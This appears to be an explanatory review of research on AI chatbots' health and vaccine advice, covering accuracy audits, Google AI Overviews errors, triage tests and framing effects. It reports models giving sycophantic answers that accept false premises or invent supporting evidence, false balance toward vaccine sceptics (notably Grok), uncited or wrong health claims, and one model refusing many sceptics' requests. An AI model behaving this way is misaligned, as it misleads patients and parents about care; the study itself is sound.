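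The models were most accurate on questions about myths, answering 93.0% correctly, compared with 82.5% of questions about doses and official recommendations. A parent who asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism is therefore more likely to get a correct answer than one who asks when the second dose is due. Accuracy also varied by vaccine, from 90.5% for influenza to 76.4% for dengue. It was 80.6% for RSV, for which US advice changed in three consecutive years.

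Chen and colleagues examined 150 of the wrong answers. In about half, the model chose a broad statement that ignored a condition specific to the vaccine. Most of the rest broke a rule about the interval between doses, the right age, or who should not have the vaccine. One model recommended two doses for people aged 15 and over who needed three. Another did not identify pregnancy as a reason to avoid a live vaccine, an exception that a short summary of the MMR advice can also omit.

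The averages make the language gap look more certain than it is. The researchers tried three prompts, including one that told the models to reason step by step. That prompt cut accuracy in Spanish from about 90% to 70.6% but made almost no difference in English. Without it, the models did better in Spanish than in English. They did worse in Chinese under all three prompts, but the questions differed between languages, so some may have been harder. When the researchers put 100 matched questions to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, they found no significant difference between languages. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* found that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and DeepSeek averaged 93% on vaccine questions in Polish.

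Multiple-choice scores probably overstate how well the models answer the public's questions. The correct answer is always among the options, and a model that guesses among four is right a quarter of the time. A parent who types a question gives no options, and a chatbot's free-form answer can be incomplete or badly balanced in ways that a multiple-choice test cannot detect. The benchmark results also don't cover the models that people use now, most of which came out after July 2025.

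The most recent check is much smaller. In October 2026, after more than 1,000 measles cases in Pennsylvania that year, a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT about the measles vaccine. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination, said the best evidence shows no link with autism, and correctly said that healthy food does not protect against measles the way the vaccine does.

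The staff then asked for help avoiding the vaccine. When they requested key papers on its health risks, ChatGPT offered to separate real side effects from retracted findings but listed no papers. When they asked what to tell a doctor in support of refusing, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence behind each worry. It found a practice in Philadelphia that accepts unvaccinated children, but pointed out that accepting them is different from being willing to sign an exemption.

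ChatGPT answered these questions well, although leading questions often draw worse answers. But the centre calls its test informal and reports neither a rubric nor repeat runs. The test shows that ChatGPT can handle such questions well, but not how often it fails.

Omissions are a bigger problem in clinical advice, where a case usually calls for more than one action. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 real cases in which a general doctor had asked a specialist for advice, with ten altered versions of each. Specialists rated the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

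That last figure indicates what might happen without the AI, a comparison most audits of public chatbots lack. The cases came from doctors, though, so the results cannot be applied to a parent's question about measles. Wu and colleagues also entered some of the cases by hand in the products themselves. In every comparison they could make, the products scored lower than they had through the programming interface that researchers normally use. The two sets of tests were run up to two months apart, which may explain some of the gap, but audits that rely on that interface may overstate the quality of what users see.

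### Google's AI Overviews

In January 2026 the *Guardian* published an investigation of the health advice in AI Overviews, Google's AI search summaries. Its reporters ran searches and showed the summaries to charities and medical experts. A Search Engine Journal article on the findings describes several of the errors in the summaries.

One AI search overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another overview listed the Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. Doctors use it to look for early signs of cervical cancer, so a woman who believed the overview might ignore symptoms of vaginal cancer after a clear result. Stephen Buckley of the mental health charity Mind said some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous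 advice".

Another case involved the normal range for liver blood tests. In *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds "dangerous" flaws*, Edwards (2026) reports that errors about this range could lead seriously ill patients to think they were healthy. Listing only the numbers is risky because normal ranges depend on the laboratory and the patient, and someone with advanced liver disease can have results within them.

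Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots. It said that, from what it could assess, the overviews linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It also said that the "vast majority" of overviews are factual and helpful, and about as accurate as its featured snippets, the passages it copies from a single web page to answer a question. But on 11 January it removed the overviews for some of the searches, including the one on liver tests. Removing overviews one search at a time fixes only the searches somebody has reported, and people can phrase the same question in many ways.

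A later *Guardian* story, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reported that Google shows no disclaimer when a user first sees the advice, and that its disclaimers appear below the overview in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny either point.

The *Guardian*'s cases show that serious errors reached the public, but not how common such errors are, because the reporters were looking for them. Google's claim about the "vast majority" doesn't give a rate either. The reporters also found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times, which makes any single case hard to check afterwards.

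Hu and colleagues ran 1,508 Google searches on pregnancy and baby care and had people, rather than software, judge the answers. An AI overview appeared in 84% of the searches, and 22% showed both an overview and a featured snippet. In a third of those, the two were inconsistent. At least one of them must often have been wrong or incomplete, though Hu and colleagues did not establish which. So even if overviews are as accurate as snippets, as Google claims, that standard is not very high. Only 11% of the overviews contained a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor. Many everyday questions about babies don't need one, but the figure fits poorly with Google's statement that its overviews recommend expert advice.

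The audit by Agnoli and colleagues is larger and more recent, and it comes closer to measuring an error rate. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with rubrics written by doctors. Google showed an AI overview for 96.4% of them. Ordinary searches trigger overviews less often. An analysis by the marketing company Ahrefs, cited by Search Engine Journal, found them on 44.1% of medical searches. The HealthBench questions were much longer than a typical search, with a median of 31 words, and Google shows overviews more often for long questions.

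GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the doctors' rubrics, giving them 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. A short answer can be entirely true and still miss most of the points on a rubric, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that 46% of the overviews were wrong. The doctors had also written the rubrics for a conversation with a patient, which is a hard standard for a search-page summary of under 300 words.

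They also looked at questions for which the doctors had named a specific false or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and found that 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained the harmful content. The rate across all health searches could be a good deal lower, because doctors are most likely to write such a warning where a mistake is easy to make. The 22.2% figure also leaves out errors that no doctor foresaw, a weakness of rubrics that Farrow and colleagues demonstrated with planted mistakes.

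Agnoli and colleagues also checked the citations, and estimate that the cited page supported 56.7% of the statements that had one. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages. About one statement in five (20.8%) was a factual claim with no source. Overviews more often had no citations at all on high-risk questions (17.6%), which included possible emergencies, than on low-risk ones (6.4%).

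The researchers found no relationship between how closely an overview followed its sources and how accurate it was, so readers learn little about an overview's accuracy by checking that the cited page supports it. The choice of sources may partly explain the lack of a relationship. Google's overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in the top five ordinary results, and relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline than those results did.

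### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Some errors matter mainly because they delay care. In a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, the health version of OpenAI's chatbot. They gave it cases written by clinicians and asked how urgently each patient needed care, on a four-point scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. They reported that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, rating them as less urgent than they were. The finding drew wide press coverage.

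In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health. Only four of the test's 60 cases had the emergency department as the single correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Ramaswamy and colleagues had presented each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race and gender. Of the 64 resulting answers, 33 recommended care that was not urgent enough, and 28 of those were for the asthma cases. As with the 250 answers in Tiller's audit, the result is less certain than the number of answers suggests, because it rests on four cases and two illnesses.

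The test also differed from ordinary use because ChatGPT Health was told to pick one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first tested the effect of these instructions on an asthma case of their own, with 25 runs per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to give a letter, but recommended it every time when it could answer in prose. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 of 25 runs with letters and in all 25 with prose. Two Claude models correctly recommended it every time in both formats. In an early version of their paper, the researchers concluded that natural conversation restores accurate triage.

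They then ran the original 60 cases through six models and had to withdraw that general claim. They used the cases both as first written and as a patient might put them, and asked for either a letter or a free answer. On the four emergencies, free answers now looked worse:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, under the original instructions | 16.7% |
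| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | Letter | 20.8% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50.0% |

The free-text answers to patient-style messages that were scored as not urgent enough were all one step too low, at C ("see a doctor within 24–48 hours"). For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. Two LLM judges had to assign each answer a letter based on its main recommendation, and they often chose C. When the researchers sent the same message and required a letter, the models chose D, the next step up, in all 12 runs. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the free-text answers rated 20 out of 23 as safe.

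A patient with no ketone meter would go to hospital if they read the whole answer, but might wait for an evening appointment if they stopped at "get seen today". A test without human users cannot show which is more common.

The reply gives reason to doubt the 51.6% figure but does not provide a replacement. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia, where they work. They used only the basic version of each case, and on those versions ChatGPT Health had rated the urgency of one in four emergencies too low. The models also generated a new answer for each format, so their advice may have been different in prose, and the judges' scoring may not explain the whole difference. In every format, most runs underrated the urgency of one of the asthma cases, which described symptoms without measurements. The reviewing doctor doubted that the emergency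 department was the only acceptable answer, so those ratings may reflect disagreement about medicine as much as AI error.

In the free-text runs, 60% of the answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. Neither team let the patient reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model's questions get the same information each time before anyone grades its final advice.

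## How wording changes AI answers and readers' views on vaccines

Auditors ask every chatbot the same questions in the same words, but parents word their questions according to what they already believe. One parent might ask whether the measles vaccine is safe, while another asks how dangerous it is. That wording can change the chatbot's answer, and how the answer is worded can then change what the parent believes. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately. They measure the first by testing AI systems, but most of what they know about the second comes from experiments in which people read news articles or leaflets.

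### The same evidence, asked about in opposite ways

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, kept the evidence fixed and varied only the question. They generated 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments from Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical trials. One question in each pair leaned towards the treatment and the other against it, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". Some pairs mentioned the opinion of a friend, a doctor or a website. The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same trial abstracts for both questions in a pair, so different search results couldn't explain any difference between the answers.

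Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the medical outcome in each answer as higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment. Two answers counted as agreeing if they got the same label. To allow for chance variation, the researchers also asked the favourable question twice and used that pair of answers as a baseline.

| Conversation | Agreement, same question twice | Agreement, opposed questions | Odds ratio |
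|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.2% | 72.0% | 0.80 |
| Single question | 75.4% | 72.4% | 0.85 |
| Several turns | 78.4% | 70.7% | 0.67 |

The odds of agreement are the share that agree divided by the share that don't. They were 3.20 (76.2 / 23.8) for identical questions and 2.57 (72.0 / 28.0) for opposed ones, which gives the odds ratio of 0.80 (2.57 / 3.20).

Wording has only a small effect on the answer to a single question. About 25 out of 100 pairs of answers disagreed even when the question was identical, and about 28 disagreed when the two questions were worded in opposite ways. So someone who gets two conflicting answers from a chatbot has more reason to suspect chance than wording. A change from "the same" to "uncertain" also counted as a disagreement, so many of these pairs may not have contained opposite advice.

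The gap grew from 3 points for single questions to nearly 8 in longer conversations. In these, the user first asked how effective (or ineffective) the treatment was, then mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, then concluded that they should (or shouldn't) have it, and finally thanked the model for its advice and announced a decision. The gap generally widened with each turn, except with GPT-5.1. By the last turn the user is no longer asking a question, and the model may go along with the decision because that resembles a polite reply.

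The models were about as easy to sway with plain language as with technical terms, with no significant difference, although Yun and colleagues had expected plain language to make them easier to sway. They note that this may not hold when a system does its own searching, since plain and technical words can bring up different documents.

The researchers set the baseline by repeating only the favourable question. If models answer an odd question such as "How ineffective is X for Y?" less consistently, some of the gap comes from awkward phrasing rather than the user's leaning. Repeating the unfavourable question as well would have separated the two effects. The questions were also about treatments in general. The evidence on childhood vaccines is more one-sided than the evidence on many treatments, which probably leaves less room for wording to matter.

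### Questions that assume something false

A question can also contain a false premise, which the answer has to accept or reject. For example, "How do vaccines cause autism?" is based on the false premise that they do, and explaining how would mean accepting it.

An answer about vaccines and autism can mislead without stating that vaccines cause autism. It might say that the causes are complex, that some researchers suspect the immune system's reaction to the ingredients while others see no link, and that parents should weigh both views. A good answer would begin by saying that vaccines do not cause autism. It would add that studies of more than a million children found no higher rate among those vaccinated, and that *The Lancet* retracted the paper that started the scare. It might also explain that the idea seems plausible to many parents because signs of autism often become noticeable at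 about the age when children get the MMR vaccine.

The bad answer is sycophantic, meaning it agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, so agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count. The definition covers agreement through hedging or leaving out relevant concerns, and the bad answer does both. A grader who looked only for false sentences might let it pass. *MedRedFlag* (2026), a test built on real patients' questions, sets a stricter standard, under which an answer fails unless it directly addresses each false assumption.

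A wrong answer to a loaded question doesn't prove sycophancy, because the model might also have got a neutral version of the question wrong. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) addresses this in some trials by asking the model the medical question first and introducing the false claim only after it has answered. If the model then abandons a correct answer, ignorance is probably not the reason.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested how the strength of a user's assertion affects whether models challenge false claims. They worded each of about 13,000 claims at five levels, from a neutral question, through one that assumes supporting evidence exists, to a demand for an article with citations. Among the models tested, all from 2025, those that reason step by step before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims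 on average, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level. The same models did only slightly better with reasoning than without it. Reasoning also made them less likely to stay neutral, so their wrong answers sounded more certain.

The researchers read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 43% of them, the model had picked out supporting facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented them. In about 12%, it had invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for a piece of writing. A study cited in *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) found that larger models resist sycophancy better, but reasoning models may rationalise a user's false belief.

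These rates are probably too high for vaccine questions. Only 1,945 of the claims were about health, and most of the others came from a game in which players wrote claims about Wikipedia articles to fool people. Even so, Yun and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and colleagues in which leading models corrected false premises in questions about cancer less than half the time.

Audits that ask chatbots only neutral questions about vaccines could miss errors that appear with other wording. *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy* acknowledges this limitation in its own results, since hesitant people often state a belief instead of asking about it. Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of wording in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*. In July 2025, they put eleven myths from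 a list kept by Germany's public health institute to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A "curious skeptic" asked whether each myth was true. A "convinced believer" said there was clear evidence and expert consensus for it, and asked the chatbot to compile that evidence.

Two medical experts judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth. Laily and colleagues got a similar result with questions adapted from a vaccine conspiracy questionnaire. Reis's and Sathyanathan's tests both included Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even with reasoning on, the model left 27% of Sathyanathan's false claims unchallenged, but it refuted the vaccine myth in all 22 of its answers for Reis. The many rebuttals of well-known vaccine myths probably explain the difference, so a new rumour about a new vaccine might get an answer more like those in Sathyanathan's test.

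The believer, who most needed a correction, did get the answer that was hardest to read. On the Flesch scale, where lower scores mean harder text, readability fell from 35.9 to 30.1 for GPT-5, from 37.8 to 30.0 for Gemini and from 27.2 to 21.0 for Claude. Text that scores below 30 requires a university graduate's reading level.

All five researchers work for Pfizer, which sells vaccines, although the medical raters did not know which model had written which answer. The sample is also small, so even with no failures in 66 answers, the true failure rate could be about 4%, or about 24% if only the eleven myths count as independent. Each test ended after one answer, so the results do not show how the models respond to a sceptic who keeps arguing.

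### Users who have already said what they think

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used longer conversations in which scripted users revealed their views on vaccines to six AI systems over several messages. The users then asked whether vaccines are safe and effective, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The strongly sceptical user said that vaccines do more harm than good and that drug companies hide unfavourable results. The moderately sceptical user accepted some vaccines but thought the schedule kept growing, and knew people whose children had reacted badly. Other users were undecided, favoured vaccines or revealed no view.

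GPT-5.5 scored the resulting 5,400 answers from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (vaccines are safe and effective). Five of the six systems held to the scientific consensus, though not equally well. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged at least 9.87 with every user who stated a view. Google's Gemma 4 refused 47% of the strong sceptic's requests, and the answers it did give sceptics averaged about 8.

xAI's Grok 4.3 was the exception. It averaged 6.98 with users who had revealed nothing, 5.21 with strong sceptics and 3.71 with moderate ones. A score of 5 on this scale means that an answer presents the medical consensus and vaccine scepticism as equally credible, and 3 or 4 means that it is substantially sceptical. An average can hide a mixture of good and terrible answers, but the drop from 6.98 is large.

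Surprisingly, the moderate sceptic got worse answers than the strong one. One possible reason is that the moderate sceptic's complaints are partly reasonable (some children do react badly, and some doctors are dismissive), so a system can start by agreeing with them and keep agreeing. This matters because hesitant parents are much more like the moderate sceptic than the strong one.

These results depend on a single AI judge and on models run through the developers' programming interfaces or as local copies, not through the apps that people use. In every script, the user also said they were deciding how to vote, which may have led Grok to treat vaccines as a political topic. Timoneda found that Grok's answers about abortion changed considerably between two versions, so the vaccine result may not apply to later versions.

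Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree with something false or distorted. The models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time on average when the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Rates for users who seemed closed to disagreement varied widely by model, with 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 12.3% for GPT-5.2 and 69.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only a fifth of the messages concerned factual claims, so the exact rates may not apply to vaccines.

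Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Many chatbots now remember past conversations, so a parent's complaint about vaccine mandates last month could make today's answer about measles a little more agreeable, though the study did not test this.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support for the usual explanation of sycophancy, which is that developers train models on human ratings and people rate agreement highly. In three large sets of ratings, people preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 points. The margin was often largest when the user was right. Models may be learning to agree with users who are right, which is sensible, but then also agree with users who are wrong.

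The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to be sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested that on debate questions, where users expressed more or less certainty in one side. Their score is

S = log₁₀(P₁ / P₂)

where P₁ is how often the model gives an answer when the user leans towards it, and P₂ is how often it gives the same answer when the user leans away. A score of 0 means that the user's leaning makes no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model gives the answer ten times as often when the user favours it. Scores generally rose as users sounded more certain, and commands had a stronger effect than questions. The instruction not to be sycophantic helped some models and made others worse. It worked better to have the model consider what it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite, which cut the score for Claude Opus 4.6 from 1.40 to 0.02 when users sounded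 certain.

Bhalla and Gligorić allowed only one-word answers to questions with no agreed answer, so the method still needs testing on health questions. Checking every premise can also do harm. *Don't ‘Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) suggests that a model that checks premises badly gives worse answers to ordinary questions, presumably because it starts disputing true statements.

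### Presenting a settled question as an open one

Grok's answers to sceptics and the invented answer about autism both give false balance. Tiller and colleagues found the same fault when they audited five chatbots. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* quotes the description "hedging language that provided false balance".

Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke studied how false balance in newspaper coverage affects readers in two experiments published in 2013. In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism–vaccine controversy*, they randomly assigned 320 students to read one of four articles. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one gave only claims for it, one gave only claims against it, and one was about something unrelated to health. Students who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe,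 less inclined to vaccinate their future children, and more likely to think that experts were unsure.

The second experiment, *Heightening uncertainty around certain science*, used a similar design with 327 people to examine why this happens. The balanced article made readers think experts were divided, and that belief accounted for their lower certainty. Although the article included the correct evidence, readers took its even-handed layout as a sign of how many experts stood on each side.

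Students' plans for children they don't yet have are a weak guide to what parents do. A later study, *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš et al., 2022), measured actual vaccination and tested the reverse of false balance, which is telling people how far doctors agree. It surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90% trusted the vaccines. Most of the public thought the share was much lower, and the most common guess was 50%. Bartoš and colleagues told a random part of a sample of 2,101 people the true figure. This raised vaccination in that group by about four percentage points, and the difference lasted through nine months of follow-up.

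An AI answer that says "experts disagree" could plausibly do the opposite, particularly for someone who already suspects they do. But the Czech study corrected a false impression that was already widespread, and creating one might not have an effect of the same size.

### Gains and losses

A vaccine message can describe the same fact as a gain or a loss. "If you vaccinate your daughter, you protect her from measles" is a gain frame, and "If you don't vaccinate your daughter, you leave her exposed to measles" is a loss frame.

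Psychologists had reasons to expect gain and loss frames to work differently. People tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. Vaccination prevents disease and is very safe, so a gain frame should suit it. But a hesitant parent sees the injection itself as the risk, which would favour a loss frame.

Daniel O'Keefe and Xiaoli Nan pooled 32 studies with 11,814 participants in *The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination* (2012). They found no significant difference in persuasiveness between messages about the benefits of vaccination and messages about the risks of not vaccinating. The average could hide opposite effects in different groups, and later researchers have looked for such effects but have not agreed on a reliable rule for when each type of message works better.

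*In COVID-19 Health Messaging, Loss Framing Increases Anxiety with Little-to-No Concomitant Benefits* (Dorison et al., 2022) reports a much larger experiment, which tested messages about precautions such as staying at home on 15,929 people in 84 countries during the pandemic. Loss frames made people more anxious but again barely changed what they intended to do. The messages weren't about vaccines, but together with the earlier meta-analysis, the results suggest that it matters little whether a chatbot talks about protection or exposure.

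### Relative and absolute risk

The way an answer presents numbers matters more. A relative risk compares two groups, while an absolute risk says how many people are affected. About 4 in 10,000 one-year-olds have a fever-related seizure in the week or two after separate injections of the MMR and chickenpox vaccines, compared with about 8 in 10,000 after the combined vaccine. An answer could correctly say that the combined vaccine doubles the risk or that it adds about 4 cases per 10,000 children, but the first sounds much more alarming. These seizures rarely cause lasting harm, and an answer that leaves this out would mislead in either format.

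Absolute figures can mislead too. In the main trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, 162 of about 18,300 people in the placebo group caught the disease, compared with 8 of about 18,200 who had the vaccine.

| Format | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the vaccine | 162 / 18,300 | 0.88% |
| Risk with the vaccine | 8 / 18,200 | 0.04% |
| Absolute reduction | 0.88% − 0.04% | 0.84 percentage points |
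| Relative reduction | 0.84 / 0.88 | 95% |

The 0.84 covers only about two months, during which most people in either group were never exposed to the virus, but opponents of the vaccine quoted it as if it showed that the vaccine hardly worked. The absolute benefit grows over time and as infection becomes more common, while the 95% depends much less on either. An answer that gives a vaccine's harms in relative terms and its benefits in absolute terms can make the vaccine look bad even if every number is correct. The fairest answer gives both risks for the same number of people and states the period.

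In *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, Akl and colleagues (2011) reviewed experiments on how risks are presented. People understood relative and absolute risk reductions about equally well but found relative ones more persuasive by 0.66 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Most of the studies used hypothetical choices.

An episode in Britain suggests that wording can change real choices too. In 1995 the official drug safety committee warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots, from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and there were about 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year, according to *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer and colleagues, 2007). Nobody ran a controlled experiment, so other causes may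 have contributed. The warning was accurate, and an AI system that summarised it faithfully would have passed on the same alarm.

### Which wordings researchers have tested with AI

Nearly all of this evidence on readers comes from text that people wrote. No published experiment seems to have tested how readers' beliefs change when AI-written vaccine answers include false balance, state the same risk in relative or absolute terms, or use gain or loss frames. The effects would probably persist with AI-written text, but they could be larger or smaller because a chatbot, unlike a newspaper article, answers one person's question and can respond to objections.

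*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot. Belief rose when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell when it argued against it. This shows that unsure people can move in either direction, but a chatbot told to argue for a conspiracy is very different from one that hedges too much about measles.

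Researchers have also tested the effect of tone. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes an experiment with 477 adults and a chatbot called Aida. A chatty, humanlike style made people more confident in Aida's false health advice. The facts were equally wrong in either style, so the style alone caused the increase in confidence.

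Studies of whole conversations can't easily isolate the effects of wording. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, 149 students used ChatGPT to check claims about flu vaccination and climate change, and the researchers coded the communication strategies in its replies. But the students chatted freely, so the researchers didn't randomly assign those strategies. Trials of persuasive vaccine chatbots have a similar limitation when they compare a complete chatbot with a leaflet or nothing.

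### Receptive answers that still disagree

If friendliness makes false advice more convincing, it might do the same for true advice, and a hesitant parent is unlikely to listen to a chatbot that lectures. Psychologists call the relevant quality receptiveness, which means showing that one has understood the other person's view and taken it seriously. People usually show it by acknowledging the other person's perspective, stressing points of agreement and hedging their own claims, though hedging can create false balance.

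An AI answer about vaccines can be receptive to a person's worries without hedging the facts. Suppose a parent writes that they are worried about the MMR vaccine because a cousin's son developed autism soon after having it. The answer can say that the timing would frighten anyone, that it makes sense to ask, and that some children do get a fever or a rash. It should then say that the vaccine does not cause autism, because softening that statement with "may" or "most experts think" would make the answer sycophantic.

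Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested whether a reply can be receptive without being sycophantic, using posts in which people asked Reddit whether they had behaved badly. They had an LLM rewrite replies that told the poster they were in the wrong, to make the replies more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. Yet common measures of sycophancy rated the rewritten replies as more sycophantic, because those measures count features such as validation and positivity. A developer who trained a model to score well on such measures could end up making it colder without making it less sycophantic.

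Two hundred people then compared original and rewritten replies. They preferred the receptive versions and thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to them. Rewriting raised the quality ratings of human replies by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale, but those of AI replies by only 0.13. AI replies may already be about as receptive as readers want. If so, making a chatbot warmer would improve its replies little and could make them less accurate. Reis and colleagues cite research in which models trained to sound warmer gave less accurate answers.

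Participants in this experiment judged replies to other people's disagreements, so it can't show whether a receptive correction would change a hesitant parent's mind. When Isley and colleagues simply told models to be more receptive, the models could also become more deferential. The researchers lowered this risk by having each model settle on its own judgement before writing the reply, which made it much more receptive without changing its verdict.

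## How AI errors spread beyond the first reader

A parent who gets a wrong answer about the measles vaccine from a chatbot may repeat it to a partner or paste it into a parents' group chat. Infodemiology is the study of how health information and misinformation are distributed in a population and what effects they have. Its methods were developed for public posts and web searches, and they work much less well on private chatbot conversations.

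### What infodemiology measures

Researchers studying the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism can count how many posts make the claim (supply), how many people see them (exposure), how many like, share or comment on them (engagement) and how many think the claim is true (belief). Posts that nobody sees add only to supply. Engagement is a poor guide to belief because people also share claims they don't believe, sometimes to mock them.

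Supply and engagement are the easiest to measure, because researchers can collect and count public posts that contain certain keywords, though these samples miss closed groups and private messages. Platforms record how many people saw a post but often don't publish the number, so researchers also survey people about what they have heard, and the answers depend on memory. Researchers can measure belief only by asking people.

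Search data show what people want to know. Gunther Eysenbach, who coined the word "infodemiology" in 2002, later bought a Google advertisement that appeared when Canadians searched for flu. The number of clicks correlated closely with the number of flu cases that laboratories reported the following week. Google built a larger system on the same idea, but in the 2012–13 season it predicted more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the CDC recorded. People search for flu when they are ill, but also when it is in the news.

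Health agencies use what they call social listening to find rumours and gaps in official advice. Staff read online posts, search trends, news stories and questions to telephone helplines. The CDC published regular social listening reports during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. This method can pick up a new rumour within days, but it over-represents people who post a lot.

### Treating a claim like an infection

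Epidemiologists describe an outbreak with a reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. For a claim, R is the average number of new sharers that each sharer produces. If n people start sharing and R is below 1, the expected total is

n × (1 + R + R² + …) = n / (1 − R)

If 200 new people see each post of a false claim about a vaccine, then R, the average number of reposts each post leads to, is 200 times the share of viewers who repost the claim.

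| Viewers who repost | R | Total sharers from 100 starters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.40% | 0.8 | 500 |
| 0.45% | 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.55% | 1.1 | Grows until few new people are left |

R is the average number of new sharers each sharer produces. When it is near 1, a small change in how willing people are to share greatly changes the total number of sharers. A chatbot's error mostly affects the number of starters, the people who post the claim first. If a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 10,000 people and 1% of them post it, there would be 100 starters and, with an R of 0.8, about 500 sharers in total. Halving the chatbot's error rate would halve both numbers but leave R unchanged.

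Cinelli and colleagues (2020), in *The COVID-19 social media infodemic*, fitted models of this sort to posts about the pandemic on five platforms and estimated an R above 1 for each. But people also posted because the virus had reached their country, and a model that attributes all growth to sharing will overestimate R.

The analogy has deeper problems. An average hides the difference between a parent with 50 followers and a celebrity with 50 million. Goel, Watts and Goldstein found in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (2012) that most cascades in seven online settings were small and ended within one step of the person who started them. Claims that reach millions often do so because a large account or a recommendation algorithm shows them to many people at once. People may also need to hear a claim from several friends before they repeat it. They can change the claim as they pass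 it on, which makes it hard to say what is spreading.

The contagion model fits chatbots badly because a chatbot answers many people separately rather than picking up a claim from one user and passing it to the next. It is more like a broadcaster, but nobody outside the company can monitor what it tells its users as a whole.

### Why most chatbot errors can't be counted

If ChatGPT gives a parent a wrong answer, the error isn't publicly visible. The company has the conversation, but privacy limits what even its own researchers can do with it. Microsoft's Copilot researchers, for example, worked from summaries and did not grade the answers. If the parent later posts that the vaccine causes autism, researchers sampling social media can find the post, but they can't tell from it whether the idea came from a chatbot, a relative or an old website.

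An error can be traced when it contains something that exists nowhere else, such as the name of a made-up disease or the title of a made-up paper. The two best-documented cases are of this kind, so they show how errors can spread but are a poor basis for estimating how often ordinary errors do.

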